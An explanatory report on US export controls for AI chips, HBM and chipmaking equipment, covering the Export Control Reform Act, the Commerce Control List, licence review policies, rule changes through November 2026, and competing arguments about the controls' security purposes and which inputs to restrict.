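# Export controls on AI chips and related inputs: what they cover and why

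## How chip export controls work and what they cover today

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such rules to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to much of the memory, equipment and know-how used to make them. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the rules and cites China's military modernisation as the reason for them. The Netherlands and Japan also restrict exports of some chipmaking equipment, and China restricts exports of minerals that chipmakers need, but the American rules are the most extensive.

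### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips that data centres buy. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, and Huawei designs the best-known Chinese ones. Engineers use specialised software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, share the market for this software with the German-owned Siemens EDA.

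Almost none of these designers own a factory, so they send the finished layout to a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry uses light to project the pattern onto a silicon wafer, etches it, deposits new material and repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading AI chips designed outside China. Samsung in South Korea is a distant second, and SMIC in Shanghai makes chips for Huawei. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits and more computation per watt. US rules class logic chips, which process data rather than store it, as "advanced-node" from roughly the 16/14-nanometre generation onwards.

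Foundries depend in turn on chipmaking equipment. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* describes American companies as the historically dominant suppliers of chipmaking equipment, which is fair for every step except lithography. It places most chip manufacturing in Asia, with logic chips made in Taiwan, South Korea and now Japan, and memory made in South Korea, Japan and South Korean companies' plants in China.

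An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from waiting. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. Packaging then joins the processor and memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC does much of this work, and specialist firms such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States also do some. Server makers mount the finished packages on boards, and data-centre operators, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, link thousands of servers together. Many people who use the chips rent computing power over a network rather than own the hardware.

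The October 2022 controls targeted several points along this chain. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists high-end chips, the design tools and equipment China could use to make its own chips, and the Western components it could use to build its own equipment. Few companies operate at each stage, and most of them are in the United States or allied countries, which makes control feasible. But Nvidia's chips are typically made in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only exports from the United States would miss them. BIS therefore also claims authority over some goods made abroad with specified American technology, software or equipment, under its foreign direct product rules.

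### The law behind the rules

President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act on 13 August 2018 as part of that year's defence authorisation law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites three of the Act's sections. Section 1753 gives the authority to regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Section 1754 covers the list of controlled items and the licences. Section 1762 lets BIS put a rule into force without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments. The government also restricts exports under other laws, including the Arms Export Control Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (Fergusson and Kerr, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021).

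The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued most of the main chip rules as "interim final rules", which bind exporters at once and take comments afterwards. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, three days before its official publication. This speed makes the rules less well drafted. BIS received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and others asked for more time to prepare. BIS rejected the first complaint but simplified the text anyway. It answered the requests for more time by saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile components.

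The rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They deal mainly with "dual-use" items, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as items with both civil applications and applications in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction. AI chips fit this definition because an online shop and a weapons laboratory can use the same processor. The EAR also cover any other item that warrants control and that no other US agency exclusively controls. Any item they cover is described as "subject to the EAR", whether or not exporting it requires a licence.

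### Reading the control list

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List to find out whether it needs a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure*, the list has ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9), each divided into the same five groups of equipment and components (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). Every entry has an export control classification number that shows its category and group.

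The number for AI chips is 3A090. The 3 means electronics, the A means equipment and components, and the last three digits show the reason for control and distinguish the entry from neighbouring ones. HBM is covered by paragraph 3A090.c. Computers that contain the chips fall under 4A090, in the category for computers, and chipmaking machines fall under group 3B. In October 2023 BIS also added ".z" paragraphs to nine other entries, so that a product containing a controlled chip does not escape the chip controls when another entry, such as the one for encryption equipment, describes it better. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99. Most of them need no licence unless the buyer, the use or the destination is restricted.

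The licence requirement for AI chips rests on "regional stability", even though their classification number falls in the 000 to 099 range, which the official table assigns to national-security controls. The Congressional Research Service (2022) explains that national-security items are those on the common list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996. Its members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, then apply them through their own laws. Decisions require consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an addition. China is not a member. Controls for regional stability need no such agreement, so the United States could impose the chip rules alone in October 2022. Similar allied controls came later, through what CSIS describes as a major diplomatic effort.

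### Destination, buyer and use

Once an exporter has the classification number, three separate tests apply, and failing any one of them is enough to require a licence.

The destination test usually relies on the control list, which gives each item's reasons for control, and the Commerce Country Chart, which shows which reasons apply to each country. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the two together determine whether a listed item needs a license for a given country. For AI chips, the regulations name the destinations directly. The most important are the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China here includes Hong Kong, and the rules treat Macau in much the same way. Groups D:1 and D:4 add other countries that raise security or missile-proliferation concerns. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia,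 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. The test also covers ownership, so a supplier needs a license to deliver chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

The named-buyer test relies mainly on the Entity List, a public register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The Act allows BIS to list foreign persons that it determines to be a threat to US national security and foreign policy. Subsidiaries with a separate legal identity have traditionally escaped the restrictions unless BIS listed them too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, issued in September 2025, would close that gap by covering any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed entities. BIS suspended the measure that November, and its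 *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. The gap matters more for ordinary goods and older equipment than for AI chips, where the headquarters rule already covers Chinese subsidiaries.

The third test is how the item will be used. An item that would otherwise need no licence requires one if the exporter has "knowledge" that it will, for example, go into a supercomputer in China or help produce advanced-node chips there. Knowledge in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask. The newest control of this kind, from November 2026, covers chips for data centres in any country that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau.

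Manufacturers do some of the checking. When a designer without approved or authorised status orders certain advanced logic chips, the foundry or packager must presume they are controlled data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS has narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

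### Licences and how BIS reviews them

An export that requires a licence may still be allowed. Some shipments qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions, and BIS sometimes issues temporary general licences that cover a class of transactions. Otherwise, the exporter applies for an individual licence, and BIS decides together with other government departments.

The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy in the regulations. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application with no presumption either way. There is also a presumption of approval, which BIS adopted in October 2023 for AI chips going to destinations that required a licence, other than D:5 countries and Macau, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent was in one of those places.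 The choice of policy affects whether companies apply at all. When BIS moved some chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected the change alone to add about 100 applications a year.

Whether an American exporter needs a licence to sell Nvidia's H200, one of the chips that the January change covered, depends partly on where the buyer is and who owns it. The exporter can send H200s to a German-owned company in Germany without a licence, provided that the buyer is not on the Entity List and the use is not a prohibited one. It now needs a licence to send them to a Malaysian company in Malaysia, but not to an American company's data centre there, so long as it files the required reports. For a Chinese company in China, the exporter needs a licence, and BIS will review the application case by case if the exporter meets a set of conditions. BIS presumes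 denial if the buyer is the same company's subsidiary in Germany, so on paper the Chinese company has a better chance of buying the chip at home than abroad.

Before October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service, there was a presumption of denial for national-security items that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to China's military. For AI chips, the presumption now depends on the chip's performance and the buyer's location and headquarters, and BIS does not have to identify a military user.

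### The main steps since 2022

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China. |
| October 2023 | BIS rewrites the chip thresholds and extends the controls to more countries. |
| December 2024 | BIS adds HBM, more chipmaking equipment and new foreign direct product rules. |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some AI models. |
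| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and comparable or weaker chips for China to case-by-case review. |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access, adds five countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

Morrison Foerster describes this history as a progressive expansion "in fits and starts". That fits the period as a whole, but the January 2026 rule loosened the controls. Before the rule, President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts.

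The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, included a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning the learned numbers that make a trained model work. BIS never enforced the rule, but it remained in the regulations for eighteen months after BIS announced its rescission in May 2025. Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which parts still applied. The rescission removed the control on model weights but kept a few provisions, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing.

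The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules have "AI". An executive order requires the substitution, which does not change which chips need a licence. The new abbreviation can be confusing because the control list already used "SI" for "significant items".

### Four questions of scope

A chip export control must define which items it covers, how advanced an item must be before the rule applies, and how far abroad the rule reaches. As of December 2026, the US list includes AI chips, the computers that contain them, HBM and a range of chipmaking equipment, along with related software and technology, but not model weights. BIS sets the threshold for AI chips mainly by total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it processes. For manufacturing,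 it sets the threshold by the generation of the process.

Abroad, the rules apply to foreign factories that use American technology, to Chinese companies operating in third countries and, since November, to computing power accessed over a network. They are much looser for mature chips, commonly those of 28 nanometres and above, which go into cars, appliances and most weapons. Most of these chips can still go to China without a licence unless the buyer or the use triggers one. Equipment is harder to divide into mature and advanced because immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which are widely used, can print both kinds of chip.

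## Stating the security purpose: arguments for and against restricting AI inputs

The people drafting a control can't settle these questions of scope until they decide what the control is for. A rule to keep chips out of missile programmes would cover different goods and buyers from a rule to keep China's whole AI industry behind. American officials have given both reasons, among others, for the same controls, and US law limits which reasons can justify a control.

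### The test in section 1752

Section 1752 of the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* sets the policy. The government may use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only to the extent necessary for certain purposes. One is to restrict items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US national security. Another is to significantly further US foreign policy or meet international obligations. Congress used almost the same wording about military potential during the Cold War, in the *Export Administration Act of 1979*.

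An official who relies on the military ground must therefore show that the contribution is significant, that it harms US security and that the control goes no further than necessary. The official need not show that the buyer is an army or an arms maker, because military "potential" covers more than weapons. The foreign-policy ground requires no military link, and section 1752 lists protecting human rights among the aims of foreign policy.

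Economic harm comes into the test in two ways. First, officials must give it "full consideration", though no particular amount of lost sales rules a control out. Second, Congress declared that national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, and that this leadership requires American firms to compete in world markets. Officials must keep evaluating how controls affect that leadership and apply what they find "to avoid negatively affecting such leadership". The second matters more for the chip debate because it makes competitiveness part of national security. An opponent of a control can argue that it weakens the industry on which safety depends, without having to argue that profits outweigh safety. Congress added that unilateral controls are less effective on goods that buyers can easily find elsewhere.

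After October 2022, commenters quoted these passages to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS agreed to review the controls regularly and to invite public input for its annual report to Congress, which must cover the controls' effect on American technological leadership. It also wrote that worries about trade and retaliation "cannot deter" it from protecting national security. At that stage, economic harm affected how narrowly BIS drafted its controls more than whether it imposed them.

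### Denying military and intelligence uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the first chip rule on security grounds. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence, and that it was using supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. These uses depend on advanced chips. China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between civilian companies and the defence industry, so neither exporters nor US officials can reliably tell which civilian sales will help the military. BIS concluded that it had to control sales to the country as a whole.

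The argument depends heavily on military-civil fusion. Without it, officials could restrict named military users, as they had been doing. The 2022 rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. BIS had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers it believed served nuclear-weapons work, five more in 2019 and another seven in 2021 for supporting the Chinese military or its weapons programmes.

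One commenter objected that China's military systems mostly use older, less sophisticated chips made in China, which American controls barely affect. The commenter added that if China needed better chips for AI-driven weapons, it could probably make them, though slowly and at significant cost. BIS conceded that some weapons do not need the most advanced chips, but replied that hypersonic missiles do, as do the supercomputers that help engineers design advanced weapons.

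That reply answers only part of the objection. A government that can direct chips to its own laboratories will probably supply them before it supplies online shops, so a control could halve a country's stock of chips without reducing the number available to its weapons designers. The two sides disagree about how much computing power the important military uses need compared with what China can make, buy or smuggle. If a few thousand chips are enough, even a strict countrywide control will do little to limit those uses.

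Cyberattacks may need far more computing power. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, made this argument to Nvidia's chief executive in the April 2026 interview *Jensen Huang*. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained it on "fairly mundane capacity" that was "abundantly available in China". Patel replied that training was only the first step, since a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand and each copy needs chips to run on. If Patel is right, the military argument becomes partly an argument about a country's total computing power.

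### Keeping a lead in AI generally

Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made that wider argument openly. He said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". BIS later cited the speech as an example of the administration previewing its policy and controls.

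This aim may not fit the statute. Section 1752 allows controls only as far as necessary, but a lead can always be larger. In 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo used language much closer to the Act's, saying "we don't want to be more restrictive than necessary", according to Export Compliance Daily. To satisfy the military test, an official must also connect leadership in AI to military potential. BIS did so that year, writing that advanced AI models can improve the design and use of weapons. The law firm Baker McKenzie described the 2023 rules as partly a response to frontier AI capabilities that could lead to better weapons.

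Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the fullest version of the argument in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released models that came close to American performance at lower cost, and many people took this as a sign that the controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued the opposite:

1. More computing power produces better models. When training becomes more efficient, developers use the savings to train smarter models, not to buy fewer chips.
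2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips. He expected it in 2026 or 2027.
3. China cannot soon make enough competitive chips of its own.
4. Well-enforced controls can stop it from importing millions. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but hardly $100 billion.
5. If both countries have such AI, China may direct more of its talent and capital to military uses and take a commanding lead. If only the United States and its allies have it, they may gain a lasting lead, because AI can help to build better AI.
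6. The United States should therefore deny China the chips.

Amodei wrote that the goal of export controls was to prevent military dominance, and that everyone should enjoy the benefits of AI in science and medicine. But the controls cannot separate military from civilian uses very well, because a drug company and a weapons laboratory can use the same chips.

He supported the first step with a guess that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year, which made DeepSeek's savings roughly what one would expect. DeepSeek also reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, within a factor of two or three of what he thought the major American AI companies had. On this account, DeepSeek did well with a fairly large number of chips, so we can learn little from its success about what a company could do without them.

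Huang rejects the third step and much of the first. He told Patel that China can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, because it has abundant energy, and that most advances in AI have come from better algorithms rather than raw hardware. China also has about half the world's AI researchers, by his count. He said China already has more computing power than any threshold at which it would become dangerous. Patel answered that his argument didn't depend on a threshold, because "any marginal compute is helpful" for training a better model or running more copies.

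The case for a general lead depends on how this disagreement is resolved. If China already has enough computing power for all the dangerous capabilities, denying it more costs money and gains nothing. But if capability keeps rising with computing power, each shipment matters a little. Huang's own figures do little to support his argument. He called China's computing power "enormous", but he also said that the United States had 100 times more than anywhere else, which would be a very large lead to protect. Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth of the American amount.

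A temporary lead may also be useful. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release and gave American companies early access so that they could fix their software. Patel argued that those companies might not have had time to do this if a Chinese developer had reached the same level first. When he asked Huang to accept this as a potential downside of selling chips, Huang responded by pointing to the harm from withholding them.

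### Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading

A different argument for controls concerns terrorists and small hostile states more than China. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that advanced AI could help such groups make biological weapons or attack power grids and other infrastructure. They argue that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, citing analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power behind a model and its results on standard tests. Chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects that governments can count and track. They conclude that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

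In practice, controlling high-end chips means knowing where each one is. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record might earn an exemption if they report each resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and chips could report their own location and switch off if someone took them to the wrong country.

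Hendrycks and colleagues propose managing rivalry between great powers through deterrence instead. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The sabotage might begin with espionage and tampering and escalate to cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. The lasting American lead that Amodei hopes for is very close to the situation they warn about. They would still try to stop smuggling into China, so the two camps could agree on much of the enforcement while disagreeing about its purpose.

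The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to writing this purpose into American rules. Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as limiting destinations, quantities and users in an attempt to reduce the risk that malicious actors would obtain advanced models. Officials also wanted a lead over China. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised to stop "countries of concern" from using chips sold abroad to train advanced systems, while allowing ordinary uses "from telecommunications to banking".

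When Patel compared AI chips to uranium, Huang called it "a lousy analogy" and said "it's a chip that they can make themselves". This is a reasonable point about China, but no terrorist group can make an AI chip. A more serious problem is that a group that steals a trained model, or downloads a published one, may need only a few chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that chip controls are not enough on their own, and also call for better protection of model weights and for AI companies to detect and block malicious use. How useful chip controls are for this purpose depends on how much computing power an attack takes once someone else has trained the model.

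### Preventing repression and gaining bargaining power

BIS also cited human rights as a reason for the 2022 rule. It wrote that China was using AI surveillance, which depends on processing huge amounts of data efficiently, to monitor and track its citizens. In 2019, BIS had already added the Xinjiang region's public security bureau and eighteen of its local bureaus to the Entity List for their part in repressing Uighurs and other Muslim minorities.

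The argument is that American chips make mass surveillance cheaper and more thorough, and that the United States should refuse to supply them because it has an interest in not contributing to such surveillance. This clearly falls within the foreign-policy ground of section 1752. The argument gives less support to a ban on all Chinese buyers, because police bureaus are easier to name than an army's hidden suppliers. Justifying a national ban would require showing that the police can get the computing power they need through ordinary companies, and that they need chips above the performance threshold. Cameras and older processors would remain available with or without a national ban.

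Bargaining power is a less settled purpose. The closest official statement is in Sullivan's 2022 speech, where he said that technology restrictions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could do more than prevent sales and could be a "strategic asset" used to "impose costs on adversaries". The reasoning is that a country that depends on American goods suffers when it loses them, so the United States can withhold them to punish it or wear down its forces.

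Sullivan did not propose trading the controls for concessions. Doing so would mean lifting them if China gave the United States what it wanted, which fits badly with the controls' other purposes. A chip that makes a significant contribution to China's military potential will still do so after China makes a trade concession, such as agreeing to buy more soybeans. Officials who treat a control as negotiable also make it harder to persuade allies and judges that it was necessary for security.

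China can also use export controls as leverage. One commenter warned BIS that its controls might "boomerang" if China retaliated with its own, and BIS responded by restating its security reasons. Those reasons explain why BIS was willing to risk retaliation, but that risk is the main issue for anyone who wants to use the controls as leverage. That leverage depends on which side can replace the other's goods sooner, which is not obvious because China controls minerals that chipmakers need.

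### Selling to keep China dependent

Huang argues that selling American chips to China serves American security. In remarks reported by Fortune (2025), he called it a mistake not to have China's AI researchers "build AI on American technology". Chinese developers publish many models that anyone can download. If they build them on Nvidia's chips and software, he expects the models to run best on American machines, so customers in India, the Middle East and Africa will want those machines too. If they have to use Huawei's chips, he expects the models to create demand abroad for Huawei's technology instead. Huang would still give American customers the newest chips first. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

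The Trump administration adopted part of this reasoning in January 2026, when it moved the H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the change necessary to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but attached conditions to protect American supply and keep China's capabilities from overtaking America's. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Amodei called the decision "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

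Patel doubted that the dependence would last. Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, so a capable developer can evidently switch. Tesla and Apple sold excellent cars and phones in China for years, but Chinese manufacturers still came to dominate those markets. Huang replied that "we are not a car" and argued that computing platforms such as Intel's x86 and Arm have lasted for decades because replacing them takes a lot of time and money. Moving a model to different hardware, he said, also takes a lot of work.

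They disagree about the cost of switching. Both may be right about different customers. A small company in Kenya will probably use whatever works immediately, while a leading laboratory can pay engineers to adapt its models to several kinds of chip. But supporters of denial care most about the leading Chinese laboratories, which can switch most easily. Dependence also gives the United States leverage only if it is prepared to cut off supply at some point. Huang's main claim is about standards and market share, which do not require that threat but also do less to stop a Chinese laboratory from building a dangerous model on American hardware. When Patel raised that possibility, Huang agreed that it would be bad and said that there was "no guarantee either way".

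Huang has a commercial interest in the outcome of this debate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* treats him as an unreliable narrator arguing for his own business. Amodei has an interest too, since Chinese developers compete with Anthropic. Huang complained that the policy hurt the chip industry "all for the benefit of one company". These interests are a reason to check both men's factual claims, but they do not show who is right.

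### Faster substitutes and lost research money

Restrictions may also help the industry they are meant to hold back. Huang told Patel that the controls had "accelerated their chip industry" and forced Chinese AI developers to focus on domestic designs. He pointed to Huawei's record year and to several Chinese chip companies that had gone public. An earlier commenter told BIS that the 2022 rule had significantly boosted China's suppliers of chipmaking materials.

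BIS accepted that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gap. It replied that it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items", which Chinese buyers need and Chinese companies do not make, and that it would adjust them as this changed. Amodei added that Huawei's chips were much less capable than Nvidia's and that China might not be able to make enough of them. Patel argued that even if China eventually manufactures all the chips it wants, the next few years could be the critical ones.

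Settling this requires an estimate of how fast China's chip industry would have grown if Nvidia had kept selling. The industry's growth since 2022 is not enough evidence, because China wanted its own chip industry before the controls. Supporters of denial compare Chinese output with the number of chips China would otherwise have imported over the next few years, while opponents look at how strong Chinese competitors will be after that. Denial could reduce China's computing power in 2027 and increase it in 2035. People have good reason to accept that tradeoff if they expect the decisive advances in AI to come soon, but not if they expect a long contest.

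A commenter told BIS that American companies often put their Chinese revenue into research and development, which keeps them ahead of Chinese and other foreign competitors. If the controls reduce sales, research may fall too, which would damage the leadership that section 1752 directs officials to protect. BIS replied that focused controls left civilian trade largely unaffected. It also agreed with another commenter that the CHIPS Act, which provided over $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry, would help maintain American leadership.

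A better reply comes from Huang himself, who told Patel that Nvidia had a shortage of chips. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, it can sell a chip that does not go to China to another customer and lose little revenue. This reply does not hold for a company with idle factories, or for Nvidia if demand elsewhere weakens. It therefore depends on whether a supplier is short of customers or capacity, which may differ between chips and chipmaking equipment and from year to year.

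### The charge of containment and the fear of a race

Critics in China and elsewhere see the controls as an attempt to hold back the country's development. In an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) attacked the "ideological Cold War mentality" of the US National Security Strategy, then discussed Sullivan's plans for technological leadership. Less hostile observers have also used the word "containment". *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a briefing by the American law firm Covington, described the rules as reflecting the Biden administration's "new approach to technology containment".

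BIS denied that the controls were protectionist. It said that it wanted trade with China to continue, that it was restricting only what security required, and that military-civil fusion had made this harder. The denial is more convincing for a control on missile laboratories, which does not amount to containment, than for a policy of keeping the largest possible lead in technologies that Sullivan himself called sources of economic growth. That policy is much closer to containment, even if the people behind it care only about security. One test of the charge is whether Chinese hospitals, banks and universities can still get the computing power they need for ordinary work.

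Some people who worry about AI safety fear instead that denying a rival AI inputs will make a race more dangerous. Huang appealed to this fear when he told Patel that "victimizing them, turning them into an enemy, likely isn't the best answer", and called for American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for. Hendrycks and colleagues argue more specifically that a superpower will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, so a country that falls far enough behind may attack its rival's data centres.

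Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he could have warned about racing for years and still support controls. Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed", and that his worry was about the United States and China being equally matched. When two rivals are level, neither can slow down to test a model without falling behind, while a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to be more careful.

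This works only if the leader uses its lead to improve safety rather than to go faster, and if the country behind tolerates its position. The disagreement about controls here is over how Beijing will respond. A lead makes everyone somewhat safer if Chinese leaders respond to the controls by negotiating or by patiently building their own industry, but it may make everyone less safe if they respond with sabotage or by cutting corners on safety. Export controls don't rule out talks, so Huang's call for dialogue is not in itself a reason to sell more chips.

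### From purpose to scope

Suppose that a Chinese online retailer with no known military customers wants to buy 10,000 advanced AI chips. An official who wants to deny weapons uses might approve the sale if the chips are very unlikely to reach the military. For an official who wants to preserve a general lead, the buyer hardly matters, because the chips add to China's total computing power in any case. One such order is small compared with the millions of chips Amodei discusses, but a hundred would total a million. An official concerned with terrorists will mainly want to know that the chips stay where the retailer says they are. Huang would make the sale, provided that American customers had better chips and had them first.

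The current rules fit the second official's view best, because they cover every Chinese buyer and most sources of computing power. Defending them as a way to deny military uses requires relying heavily on military-civil fusion and explaining why the rules are so loose for the mature chips in many weapons.

Officials have stated more than one purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from November, commits the United States both to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and to preventing its use against national security. These aims are compatible when the customer is in Germany, but when the customer is in China, officials have to decide which comes first. The table shows how much of the rule's scope depends on that decision.

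| Purpose | Goods to control | Buyers and places to cover | Where to draw the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny weapons and intelligence uses | Whatever the weapons and their designers need, including some mature chips | Named military users and their suppliers, or the whole country if officials cannot tell them apart | The item's contribution to a particular military task |
| Keep a general lead in AI | Every source of computing power: AI chips, HBM, chipmaking equipment and rented computing | All buyers in the rival country, and its companies abroad | The total computing power available to the rival |
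| Keep dangerous capabilities from spreading | Advanced AI chips and the weights of dangerous models | Worldwide, with a ban for terrorist groups and small hostile states | Whether officials can account for the chips, and how much computing power an attack needs |
| Prevent repression | Surveillance systems and the chips that run them | Police forces and their suppliers, in any country with serious abuses | The item's usefulness for surveillance |
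| Gain bargaining power | Goods that the other country needs and cannot soon replace | The country whose conduct the United States wants to change | The cost to that country compared with the cost to the United States |
| Keep China dependent on American technology | Only the newest chips | Military users, with sales open to most others | Below the best American chip but above the best Chinese one |

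## Choosing which inputs to control

A stated purpose narrows the choice of goods without settling it. An official who wants to keep a general lead in AI could try to withhold chips, the machines that make them, design software, engineers, trained models or research ideas. Five tests help to tell which of these a government can usefully withhold:

- Few suppliers. A government has to persuade or compel every company that sells the item, which is feasible with three companies in friendly countries and hopeless with three hundred.
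- Slow substitution. A control buys only as much time as the buyer needs to make the item or learn to do without it.
- A large effect on capability. Losing the item should noticeably weaken what the buyer can do with AI.
- Physical traceability. Inspectors can count machines and go looking for them, but they can't do that with an idea.
- A small civilian share. The fewer ordinary businesses rely on the item, the less a control costs and the easier it is to defend under section 1752.

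The table applies these tests with China as the buyer. The entries are rough judgements, and several would differ for a country with no chip industry.

| Input | Suppliers | Time to replace | Effect on AI capability | Traceability | Civilian users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | A few designers, mostly using TSMC | Years, for equal quality and numbers | Very large, within months | Good, though smugglers can hide small loads | Mostly cloud and internet companies |
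| HBM | Three | Years | Large, because processors wait without it | Good for loose stacks, worse inside finished chips | Mostly the same companies |
| Manufacturing equipment | One to four for the hardest steps | Up to a decade or more | Large, but after years | Very good | Chipmakers, including makers of mature chips |
| Equipment components | One or two for some optics, many for pumps and valves | Varies widely | Indirect | Poor for small parts | Many industries |
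| Design software | Three | Years, for a full set of advanced tools | Indirect, through later chips | Poor for copies, better for updates | Every chip designer |
| Materials | A few for the purest, many for the rest | Months to years | Indirect | Poor, because factories use them up | Every chipmaker |
| Skilled people | Many thousands of individuals | Months to years | Large but hard to measure | Poor | The whole industry |
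| Cloud services | A few giants and many small firms | Days to months, by renting elsewhere | Large and immediate | Fair, since operators keep records | Businesses of every kind |
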